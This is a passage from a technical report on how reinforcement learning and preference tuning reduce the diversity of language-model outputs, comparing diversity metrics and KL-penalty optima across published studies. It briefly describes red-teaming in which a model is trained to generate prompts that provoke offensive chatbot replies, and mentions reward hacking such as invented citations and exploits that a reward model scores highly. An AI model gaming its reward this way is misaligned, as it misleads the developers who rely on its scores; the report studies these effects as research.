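| KL-penalised | Be the first to know. No one covers what is happening in our | 3,560 | 1.0 |
| GDC | This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable | 1 | 1.0 |

### Which metric catches which failure

Plain reinforcement learning produced incoherent text that repeated a few words of praise. All three metrics detect this failure. Distinct-n falls because each text repeats itself, self-BLEU rises because the texts share phrases such as "high quality performance", and the KL divergence is large because GPT-2 would hardly ever write such text. Counting exact copies would not have detected the failure, since each of the texts that Khalifa and colleagues print occurred only once.

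The likelihood-weighted policy returned the same sentence all 10,000 times. The sentence repeats no word, so its per-output distinct-1 is perfect, but self-BLEU is 1, the worst possible score. KL also detects the collapse. By the least-KL formula, it would be 13.8 nats if GPT-2 wrote the sentence once in a million texts.

It may seem odd that rewarding text for being likely under GPT-2 caused a more complete collapse than ignoring GPT-2 altogether. The KL divergence can be split into two parts:

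$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \pi(y)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln b(y)\right]$$

The first part grows as the policy concentrates on fewer outputs, and the second grows as it writes text that is unlikely under the base model. A likelihood reward similarly discourages unlikely text, but it does nothing to discourage concentration. Suppose two texts both meet the condition and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 under the base model. Their rewards equal those probabilities, so the best policy always writes the first text. Its output stays fluent but has no variety.

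Copies of just two sentences made up 80% of the KL-penalised policy's texts. Self-BLEU in the *Texygen* version must be at least 0.80, because every copy has an exact match among its references. The pairwise version could be as low as 0.32, which is the chance that two random texts are copies of the same sentence if the two sentences are equally common. Per-output Distinct-n would again look normal.

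The penalised objective doesn't explain this collapse. Every suitable text received the same reward, so the best policy under the penalty keeps all of them in GPT-2's original proportions, whatever the value of beta. GDC targeted those same proportions and produced varied texts, so GPT-2 is very unlikely to have given the two sentences such high probability. The training run must have ended far from the best policy for its own objective. Diversity therefore still needs to be measured when the objective includes a penalty.

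Worse text can also get good diversity scores. In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues compared GDC with CTRL, a larger model that users steer with control codes, on 500 continuations of short openings such as "The pizza". For positive sentiment, CTRL had better distinct-1 (0.82 against 0.76) and self-BLEU (0.90 against 0.95). But its average perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under another language model, was 77, compared with 14 for GDC. Perplexity was calculated with a GPT-2 model, which probably favoured GDC because GDC also started from GPT-2. Even so, some of CTRL's printed samples are nonsense.

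### Self-BLEU as the KL weight falls

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a version of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to write questions that provoke offensive replies from a chatbot (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). The questions need to vary because a thousand versions of one question mostly test for the same fault.

They first used supervised learning to tune the model on questions that had already worked. This tuned model was the base model for reinforcement learning, in which they gave the KL penalty a weight of $\alpha$ and the reinforcement learning loss a weight of $1 - \alpha$. For each version, they scored 2,598 questions. Their self-BLEU takes the highest BLEU score between a question and a sample of 1,000 others, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also reported pooled distinct-3 as a percentage:

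| Source of the questions | Self-BLEU | Distinct-3, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a prompt, no tuning | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Supervised learning (the base model) | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human writers | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At $\alpha = 0.4$, reinforcement learning barely reduced variety, and the supervised stage before it had reduced it more. The resulting questions were about as varied as those of human writers by self-BLEU, but less varied by distinct-3. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.35 reduced the penalty's weight relative to the reward by only 19%, yet self-BLEU rose by more than 27 points. A further cut of 20% added only 5 points. With just three settings, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but variety clearly didn't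 decline in proportion to the penalty. A developer who tests one value of the coefficient and finds no problem may therefore be very close to a value that causes a collapse.

At $\alpha = 0.3$, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on "If you were invisible, what would you do?". The self-BLEU score shows that many questions were alike, but you have to count words or read the questions to find out what they had in common.

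The scores probably understate the collapse, because Perez and colleagues kept sampling until they had enough different questions, so exact copies don't count towards self-BLEU. Under this procedure, Khalifa and colleagues' two repeated sentences would have counted only once each.

Self-BLEU, distinct-3 and two statistics based on word and n-gram frequencies all ranked the versions of the 280-billion-parameter model in the same order. This is expected for short questions all generated from the same prompt, since a shared template affects every count of words or phrases.

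### Variety within and across inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested which stage of RLHF reduces variety. They tuned LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised tuning on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then with reinforcement learning using a reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The supervised model served as the base model. They also applied best-of-16 to the supervised model, sampling 16 summaries per post and keeping the one that the same reward model scored highest. If RLHF reduced variety but best-of-16 did not, the reward model alone couldn't be responsible.

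For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries at temperature 1. If $D$ is a diversity metric and $O_i$ is the set of summaries for post $i$, they computed two scores:

$$D_{\text{per-input}} = \frac{1}{500} \sum_{i=1}^{500} D(O_i), \qquad D_{\text{across-input}} = D\left(\{\text{first summary in } O_i : i = 1, \ldots, 500\}\right)$$

The per-input score measures how much the summaries of one post differ, and the across-input score measures how much summaries of different posts differ.

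The study used three metrics, none of which was self-BLEU. The word-based metric was expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), averaged over n-grams of one to five tokens. The second used Sentence-BERT, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Its score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors. The third measured how often sentences from different outputs contradicted or implied each other.

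On the first two metrics, RLHF greatly reduced LLaMA's per-input variety but only slightly reduced its across-input variety. The third metric showed no meaningful difference. Best-of-16's across-input variety was similar to or higher than the supervised model's on the first two metrics, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the small loss across inputs. The main comparison of per-input scores covers only the supervised and RLHF models, and Kirk and colleagues leave the causes of the much larger per-input loss to future work.

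They repeated the experiment with OPT, another family of pretrained models, in five sizes. These are the results for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters:

| Metric | Supervised tuning | RLHF | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, per input | 0.79 | 0.07 | not reported |
| Sentence-BERT, per input | 0.45 | 0.06 | not reported |
| EAD, across inputs | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentence-BERT, across inputs | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

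An EAD of 0.07 is close to total collapse. Sixteen identical summaries, each with no repeated n-grams, have a pooled Distinct-n of 1/16, or 0.0625, and EAD is nearly the same as Distinct-n for samples this small, so the policy must have been giving almost the same summary of a post every time. The four smaller models scored between 0.13 and 0.16 after RLHF, compared with about 0.8 before.

The across-input scores show none of this. A developer who generated one summary per post would have measured an EAD of 0.87 both before and after RLHF. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, did lose variety across inputs, and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.69. Kirk and colleagues see the loss across inputs as evidence that RLHF pushes models towards one style or set of topics whatever the prompt. But the largest OPT model showed no such loss on either metric, so this evidence is much weaker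 than the evidence for collapse on individual prompts.

The metrics also showed no meaningful differences in diversity between training methods in Kirk and colleagues' initial tests on models tuned to follow general instructions, where outputs are longer. They suspect that the metrics suit outputs of about a sentence and that the greater length of RLHF outputs distorts the comparison. RLHF may instead have reduced diversity less on that task, but the metrics can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

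### A stronger KL penalty doesn't always preserve variety

Kirk and colleagues also tuned LLaMA with KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Higher coefficients led to lower per-input diversity and generally worse summaries, although they had expected that a stronger penalty might increase diversity at some loss of performance.

This is the opposite of what Perez and colleagues found, and it conflicts with the exact solution of the penalised objective, in which the best policy approaches the base model as beta grows. The base model here was much more varied, so the runs with high coefficients probably ended far from their best policies, as the KL-penalised GPT-2 run did. Kirk and colleagues offer no explanation. One possible cause is noise, because they put the KL term in the reward, where a larger coefficient also multiplies the random error in each estimate. Perez and colleagues instead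 added the KL divergence between next-token distributions to the loss.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports the usual expectation. It studies models that plan a path through a network one node at a time. Without a KL penalty, output diversity kept declining throughout training. With one, the models kept some of their variety but had lower training accuracy. According to the paper's analysis, accuracy was lower because the penalty stops a valid next step from becoming very likely if the base model gave it a low probability. The penalty therefore helps when the base model is already capable and can hold back learning when it is weak.

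This may explain why a high coefficient hurt the quality of Kirk and colleagues' summaries, but not why it reduced their variety. Their result comes from one model and one task, so it doesn't show that strong penalties usually cause collapse. Still, developers who raise the coefficient to restore variety should check that variety increased.

### Collapse can spread to other prompts

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that a model gave to each question over repeated samples. After reinforcement learning, models gave fewer different answers on average than their base models, even on questions they had never answered correctly.

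The second finding is more surprising, because a policy has a reason to concentrate its answers on a question it has solved, but no answer to an unsolved question has earned a reward. The paper's explanation is that training on one question changes the model's behaviour on others, so the tendency to settle on one answer carries over. If so, developers could look for collapse on prompts outside the training set, where a loss of variety is harder to mistake for justified confidence. Distinct-n and self-BLEU may measure this loss poorly, because two long solutions can reach the same answer with little shared wording.

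### Reading the three metrics together

The table below is this report's own synthesis of the results and examples so far, and no single study contains it. Distinct-n is computed separately for each output, self-BLEU compares several outputs for the same prompt, and "flat" means close to the value at the start of the run.

| KL | Distinct-n | Self-BLEU | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
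| Up | Down | Up | Looping outputs that share the same phrases, as with plain reinforcement learning on GPT-2 |
| Up | Flat | Up | A few fluent outputs repeated, as with the two sentences under the KL penalty |
| Up | Down | Flat | Outputs that each loop in their own way, or ordinary outputs that have become longer |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Useful learning, or a varied form of reward hacking such as invented citations |
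| Flat | Flat | Up | Concentration on outputs that the base model already favoured, or a larger batch |
| Flat | Down | Flat | Somewhat longer outputs, or loops on a few prompts that the average KL hides |
| Flat | Down | Up | A lower sampling temperature for the diversity metrics, or collapse on a few prompts |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Little change on average, although rare exploits and faults inherited from the base model remain possible |

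Comparing with the start of the run matters most for KL. *Evaluation Blindness* describes collapses in which the KL stabilises, so a developer who looks only at recent steps might think the policy is safe. A KL that rose to 15 nats and stayed there belongs in the "up" rows, because the policy is still far from the base model.

Distinct-n also drops in the second row's case if developers pool the outputs for each prompt before computing it. Perez and colleagues' distinct-3 and Kirk and colleagues' EAD both fell for this reason, so the pooled version is worth logging as well.

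Neither the table nor the studies behind it give a threshold for stopping a run. Human-written outputs for the same prompts can provide a normal score for comparison, as in Perez and colleagues' work. For pooled Distinct-n on $k$ outputs, a value near $1/k$ means the outputs are almost identical or very repetitive. The fourth row has no such reference point, so developers have to read the outputs or run a separate quality test.

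## Can outputs become alike in meaning while the word counts look healthy?

Outputs can become much more alike in meaning even as word counts suggest more variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras had versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, write sixteen stories for each of 500 prompts. The length-corrected Distinct score (EAD) rose from 0.23 for the pretrained model to 0.80 for one fully tuned version, while the average distance in meaning between stories for the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

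This embedding distance, which Kirk and colleagues also used, is one minus the average cosine similarity between the outputs' vectors. It is 0 if all the vectors are the same and close to 1 if the outputs are barely related.

### More varied wording, less varied meaning

The base model here is the pretrained Olmo 3. The tuned version, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

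| Task | EAD, base | EAD, Think | Embedding distance, base | Embedding distance, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Questions about contested values | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Questions that invite a common misconception | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

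Embedding distance fell on all 15 tasks. EAD rose on ten of them, mainly open-ended tasks, where variety matters most to users. It fell on the other five (two mathematics tasks, two programming tasks and one set of news summaries), so a developer watching word counts alone would have had some warning only on those five.

Part of the rise in EAD probably comes from repetition in the base model's stories, because the study's sampling temperature of 0.6 makes a pretrained model more likely to loop. At the base model's recommended settings, its stories had an EAD of 0.36, still far below Think's 0.80, and an embedding distance of 0.59. EAD covers all sixteen stories together, so it also rises when each story repeats itself less. The increase may therefore show that Think's individual stories are less repetitive, not that they differ more from one another.

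Poems by the same model family also combine varied wording with heavy reuse. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open models. For pairs of poems with the same form and topic, it measured overlap as the number of content words found in both poems divided by the number found in either. The two Olmo models had the lowest average overlap, at just under 0.10, and the highest average for any model was only 0.15. Poems with so little overlap can still share imagery. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

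### How well do word counts track content?

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, generated sets of responses whose variety they controlled, then checked whether each diversity metric ranked the sets correctly.

In one test, a language model wrote the responses and the researchers varied its temperature or a similar setting. Distinct-n and another n-gram metric tracked these changes well. In the other test, people wrote the responses. Researchers told them to give either high or low variety of content, but encouraged varied wording in both cases.

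One prompt was a question about what the speaker had missed in the first 20 minutes. The varied set of responses included "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?". In the uniform set, all five responses meant that the speaker had missed very little, including "It was pretty dull" and "Not anything that important". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, pooled distinct-1 and distinct-2 are 0.88 and 1.0 for the varied set, and 0.80 and 0.93 for the uniform set. Neither pair of scores would give a developer reason to worry.

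Across 200 such sets, Distinct-n failed to separate those with high variety of content from those with low variety, while human ratings separated them clearly. Metrics based on neural networks did better than n-gram metrics but much worse than people. Tevet and Berant also infer from the two tests that temperature mainly changes a model's phrasing and affects content much less. If so, raising the temperature until Distinct-n recovers won't necessarily restore variety of meaning.

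The second test is deliberately difficult for n-gram metrics because the writers varied their wording even when the content stayed the same. In practice, wording and content often lose variety together, as in the GPT-2 run that produced one sentence 10,000 times. A drop in Distinct-n or a rise in self-BLEU is therefore good evidence of repetition when length, batch size and sampling are held fixed. A healthy value shows that the wording varies, but it isn't reliable evidence that the meaning does.

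Human ratings are hard to use as a replacement. In pilot experiments, raters found it difficult to judge sets of more than ten responses, and they gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor quality. To address the second problem, Tevet and Berant asked raters to score the quality of one response first, then ignore quality when rating diversity.

### Three automatic measures of meaning

Embedding distance is the simplest of the three measures that Karouzos and colleagues used. The measured distance depends on the embedding model, and Ito and colleagues note that not all such models reliably place texts with the same meaning close together. The distance also does not reflect quality, so sixteen incoherent answers can score higher than sixteen good ones.

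The *Vendi score* converts the same cosine similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For $K$ outputs, a program puts the similarities in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides every entry by $K$ and finds the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These sum to one, and each gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

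For two outputs with a cosine similarity of $c$, the eigenvalues are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$. If the outputs are unrelated, $c$ is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 2. If they are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0 and the score is 1. At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 1.38. The table shows some sets of four outputs:

| Four outputs | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
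|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one unrelated | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Two unrelated pairs of identical outputs | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 4 |

The score's main weakness, shown in the second and third rows, is that three copies and an outlier get almost the same value as four outputs that are all different but fairly similar. Think's stories had a Vendi score of 2.6, down from 6.9 for the base model. A score that low could come from having only two or three plots per prompt, but sixteen different stories would also score 2.7 if every pair had a similarity of 0.8. As Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, the Vendi score does not independently confirm the drop in embedding distance, because it uses the same similarities.

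The third measure uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of outputs, a program subtracts the probability of contradiction from that of implication in each order, then averages the two results. The diversity score is one minus the average over all pairs. It is near 0 if the outputs imply one another, near 1 if they are neutral and above 1 if contradiction is more probable than implication on average. For instance, a pair with a 10% probability of implication and a 60% probability of contradiction in both orders scores 1.5.

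By this measure, the stories hardly changed, scoring 1.16 for the base model and 1.12 for Think. On the contested questions, the score fell from 1.09 to 1.04, while embedding distance fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the tuned models still make logically distinct claims, but they can't tell whether the contradictions on contested questions reflect different points of view or plain inconsistency. The score is even harder to interpret for stories, because two versions of one plot contradict each other if the hero is a sailor in one and a baker in the other.

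Inference models are also trained mostly on single sentences, so the study paired the first sentence of one output with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. Sentences paired only by position will often be unrelated, which pulls the score towards 1 whatever the outputs mean. Ito and colleagues add that the standard training data for these models has known biases, and that models trained on it weren't immediately usable for evaluating summaries.

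### Where the variety was lost

The developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after each stage of tuning, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure the loss stage by stage. They compared three lines of training:

- Think had supervised tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
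- Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. Its supervised tuning began from the supervised Think checkpoint and used examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero, a group of six models, had only reinforcement learning, applied directly to the pretrained model.

The table gives the average change in embedding distance over the 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's value:

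| Line of training | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its diversity before training used any reward. A developer who takes the supervised checkpoint as the base model and compares later checkpoints only with it would see almost no further loss, because its outputs were already alike.

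Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early drop to the narrow range of the two models that wrote Think's examples. Training the supervised Think checkpoint on Instruct's broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, which supports this explanation. It remains plausible but unproven, because Instruct's data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, and no run changed only the number of models that wrote the examples.

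RL-Zero's 93% is much less impressive than it looks. Its models kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little. They answered between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

Reinforcement learning, the final stage of Think's training, also tended to increase variety in meaning while reducing variety in wording. Embedding distance rose on most tasks, while EAD fell on nearly all of them. On general instructions, for example, embedding distance rose from 0.12 to 0.15 and EAD fell from 0.69 to 0.65. The changes are small, but a developer relying on the word counts would have concluded that variety was still shrinking.

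To see whether written-out reasoning caused the loss, the researchers made the Think models answer without it. They report that variety didn't recover on any task. Their scores support this for most tasks but not for summaries. On summaries of Reddit posts, the fully tuned model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose considerably on both sets of news summaries. But the summaries got worse on all three sets. A judge preferred only 13% of the Reddit summaries to a human-written one, down from 38%, so the extra variety may have come largely from bad summaries.

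### Removed errors and real narrowing

Wrong answers also add variety to a model's outputs. If a model used to make sixteen different mistakes on a problem and now solves it the same way sixteen times, its embedding distance falls, but few users would object. Karouzos and colleagues therefore computed the distance on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all outputs and over only the correct ones. The drop among correct outputs is a real loss of variety, and they attribute the rest of the overall drop to the removal of errors.

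The table applies this to the final Instruct model on four of the tasks. The last column divides the drop among correct outputs by the drop among all outputs:

| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
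| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's own figures for real narrowing are 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and less than 10% for HumanEval. Its text gives 38% for MBPP, which is inconsistent with the averages in its tables. The HumanEval figure for correct outputs rests on a small and probably easier set of problems, because the calculation uses only problems with at least two correct outputs and the base model solved few problems.

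The overall embedding distance can be misleading. After longer training on code, one of the RL-Zero models solved about two-thirds of HumanEval problems on a single attempt, and its overall distance was 0.44, slightly above the base model's. Among its correct programs, the distance was only 0.07, so most of its apparent variety came from programs that didn't work.

Real narrowing hurts the many systems that sample several answers and take the most common one, because this works best when the answers don't all share the same mistake. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both answered about 49% correctly on a single attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Voting over sixteen samples raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for Think.

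### Counting only outputs that are good enough

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety among poor outputs has little practical value. They propose *effective semantic diversity*, which counts only differences between outputs that meet a quality standard.

For programs, quality and meaning can both be defined by running the code, without a judge. One study used 108 programming problems with the goal removed, leaving only a description of the input, so a model could write any program that accepts it. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they return the same results on every test. The score is the number of distinct meanings among the valid programs, divided by the 32 programs sampled.

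Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a program and writes 12 valid programs, 11 of them distinct. After tuning, it makes 32 more attempts and writes 24 valid programs, 16 of them distinct. Effective diversity, the share of all attempts that yield distinct valid programs, rises from 0.34 to 0.50, but the share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 92% to 67%. Shypula and colleagues found that models tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning had higher effective diversity than pretrained models and models with only supervised tuning. Among valid programs alone, however, they produced more duplicates than the supervised models.

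For stories, a language model judged the quality of each output and the similarity of each sampled pair. A pair's score is the product of the two quality ratings and one minus the similarity. These are results for models built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, including the Tülu 3 series, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Quality | EAD | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
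| Pretrained | 32 | 96 | 70 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3, supervised tuning | 59 | 98 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 89 | 99 | 31 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 91 | 99 | 25 | 19.0 |
| Meta's own tuned version | 37 | 98 | 48 | 6.0 |

EAD was close to its maximum for every model, while the judged dissimilarity of the Tülu stories dropped from 60 to 25 after supervised tuning. Shypula and colleagues computed EAD on the four-word sequences in two stories at a time. Two stories rarely share many such sequences, so the score could hardly differ between models.

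Effective diversity stayed almost the same after supervised tuning because two large changes cancelled out. Average quality rose by a factor of about 1.55, which raised a typical pair's score by a factor of 2.4 because the formula multiplies two quality ratings. Dissimilarity fell by the same factor of 2.4.

The evidence for higher effective diversity is weaker for stories than for programs. Shypula and colleagues report a significant advantage for DPO over supervised tuning alone, but the raw scores for both methods average 16.9 across the four model pairs and three prompt styles. Meta's own tuned models scored lower than their pretrained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons. The clear gains over pretrained models come from the Tülu series.

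Despite their different headlines, both studies find that preference tuning often makes outputs more alike in meaning, and that this narrowing remains when only good outputs are compared. In both, n-gram variety tends to rise in stories and fall in code. Both also find large gains in quality, and judges preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The researchers differ mainly in what they count as a loss. Karouzos and colleagues count sixteen good stories with similar content as a loss of variety even if the base model's stories were poor, whereas Shypula and colleagues give the base model little credit for differences between poor stories.

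Effective diversity is the better measure for someone who needs many usable programs for a dataset. A developer checking for collapse during a tuning run needs separate scores for quality and dissimilarity, because the combined score stayed near 19 while the Tülu stories lost more than half of their dissimilarity.

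## Can a model collapse onto a few answers while staying close to its base model?

A model can collapse onto a few answers while staying close to its base model. Suppose the base model has five equally good answers to a prompt and gives each 20% of the time, while the tuned policy only ever gives one. By the least-KL formula, the policy's KL divergence from the base model can be as low as ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Useful learning often requires a larger divergence, and the minimum in the earlier multiplication example was 2.65 nats.

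The minimum KL for collapsing onto one answer grows slowly with the number of answers the base model gives. For a hundred equally likely answers it is 4.6 nats, below the 6-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues set for vivid descriptions. Longer answers don't raise the minimum. If each of the five answers is a 200-token text with many possible wordings, and the policy keeps the base model's mix of wordings for the answer it collapses onto, the KL is still 1.6 nats, or 0.008 nats per token. A real policy usually changes its wording too, so its KL will be higher, but you can't tell from the total how much of it came from lost answers.

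A KL penalty does little to discourage collapse onto a few answers when the KL coefficient is small. At $\beta = 0.01$, a divergence of 1.6 nats from the base model reduces the policy's reward by only 0.016.

### Two good answers under a KL penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether a policy that solved the penalised objective perfectly would give varied answers. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. The rescaling is the same for every output, so it cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

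$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{b(y_1)}{b(y_2)}\; e^{\,(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

If the base model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.01$ makes the higher-scoring answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other after tuning. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is about $10^{43}$. Reward models rarely give two equally good answers exactly the same score, so a small scoring error can determine which one the tuned model almost always gives.

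With a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every output that the base model can produce, but that probability can be too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the probability is never zero, and argues from this that the penalty prevents mode collapse. If one of the five answers in the opening example scores 0.1 more than the others and $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy gives that answer 99.98% of the time. A user would have to ask about 5,500 times, on average, to see any of the other four.

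In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward, so the exponential is 1 and the best policy keeps the base model's ratio between them. Suppose the base model gives a correct answer A 30% of the time, a different correct answer B 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives A 94% of the time and B 6%, so A is still 15 times as likely as B. Lowering $\beta$ makes wrong answers even rarer but doesn't change this ratio.

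Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, so a policy that inherits a 15-to-1 imbalance from its base model isn't multimodal by their definition. But its correct answers are exactly as varied as the base model's. If an RLVR run makes correct answers less varied, the shape of this optimum can't be the reason.

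When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, only one value of $\beta$ makes the two answers equally likely. In one of the paper's simulations, the base model gives an answer with a reward of 0.75 about 6.7 times as often as one with a reward of 1. The lower-reward answer stays more likely until $\beta$ falls to 0.132, where the two are equally likely. Below that value, the higher-reward answer is more likely, and by $\beta = 0.01$ it is about ten billion times as likely as the other.

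### Why forward KL is not an automatic cure

A language model is flexible enough to represent a distribution with more than one peak, so the target set by the objective matters more than the choice between reverse and forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that the common intuition, that reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL covers them all, comes from models too simple to fit their target. For example, when a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both.

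With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, b(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so the base model's ratio between them again survives. Unequal rewards still favour the higher-scoring answer. The table applies both formulas to the example with five equally likely answers, one of which scores 0.1 more than the rest:

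| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Best answer, reverse KL | Each other answer, reverse KL | Best answer, forward KL | Each other answer, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 15% | 45% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.005% | 92% | 2% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 99.2% | 0.2% |

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more than the type of KL. The table supports this, since both penalties concentrate the policy as $\beta$ falls, and forward KL concentrates it slightly more at $\beta = 0.1$. The type of KL still matters in practice at $\beta = 0.01$, because an answer with a probability of 2% appears fairly regularly in training, while one with a probability of 0.005% almost never does.

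### MARA: extra reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good outputs have the same probability under the best policy. In each batch, the program picks out the outputs that score above a threshold. The one with the highest base probability becomes the anchor, $z$, and every output $y$ above the threshold gets a new reward:

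$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \ln \frac{b(z)}{b(y)}$$

The second term cancels the base model's preference for the anchor. At $\beta = 0.1$, A is the anchor and B's reward rises from 1 to 1.27, so A and B are equally likely under the best policy.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B had to generate a random integer, either 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary KL-penalised training, all but one run collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers almost equally often.

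The second test tuned Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues then drew ten answers to each test prompt and scored them with a different reward model. They also estimated how many of the ten were distinct in content:

| Training | Reward on test prompts | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
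| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a gain that is hard to attribute to chance. EAD rose and embedding distance fell in all four tuned models, as they did in Olmo 3's stories. In a third test, on drug design, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569 in 10,000 evaluations, for one task and threshold), with about the same structural variety.

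MARA also removes some of the protection that a KL penalty gives against reward hacking. Its target distribution gives every output above the threshold the same probability, however rare the output was under the base model. If a reward model scores an exploit above the threshold, the exploit gets a bonus for being rare. At $\beta = 0.01$, a text whose log-probability is 100 nats below the anchor's would gain one point of reward. Because MARA equalizes probability across individual texts, an idea that can be worded in more ways also gets a larger total share of the probability.

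### The pressure from maximising expected reward

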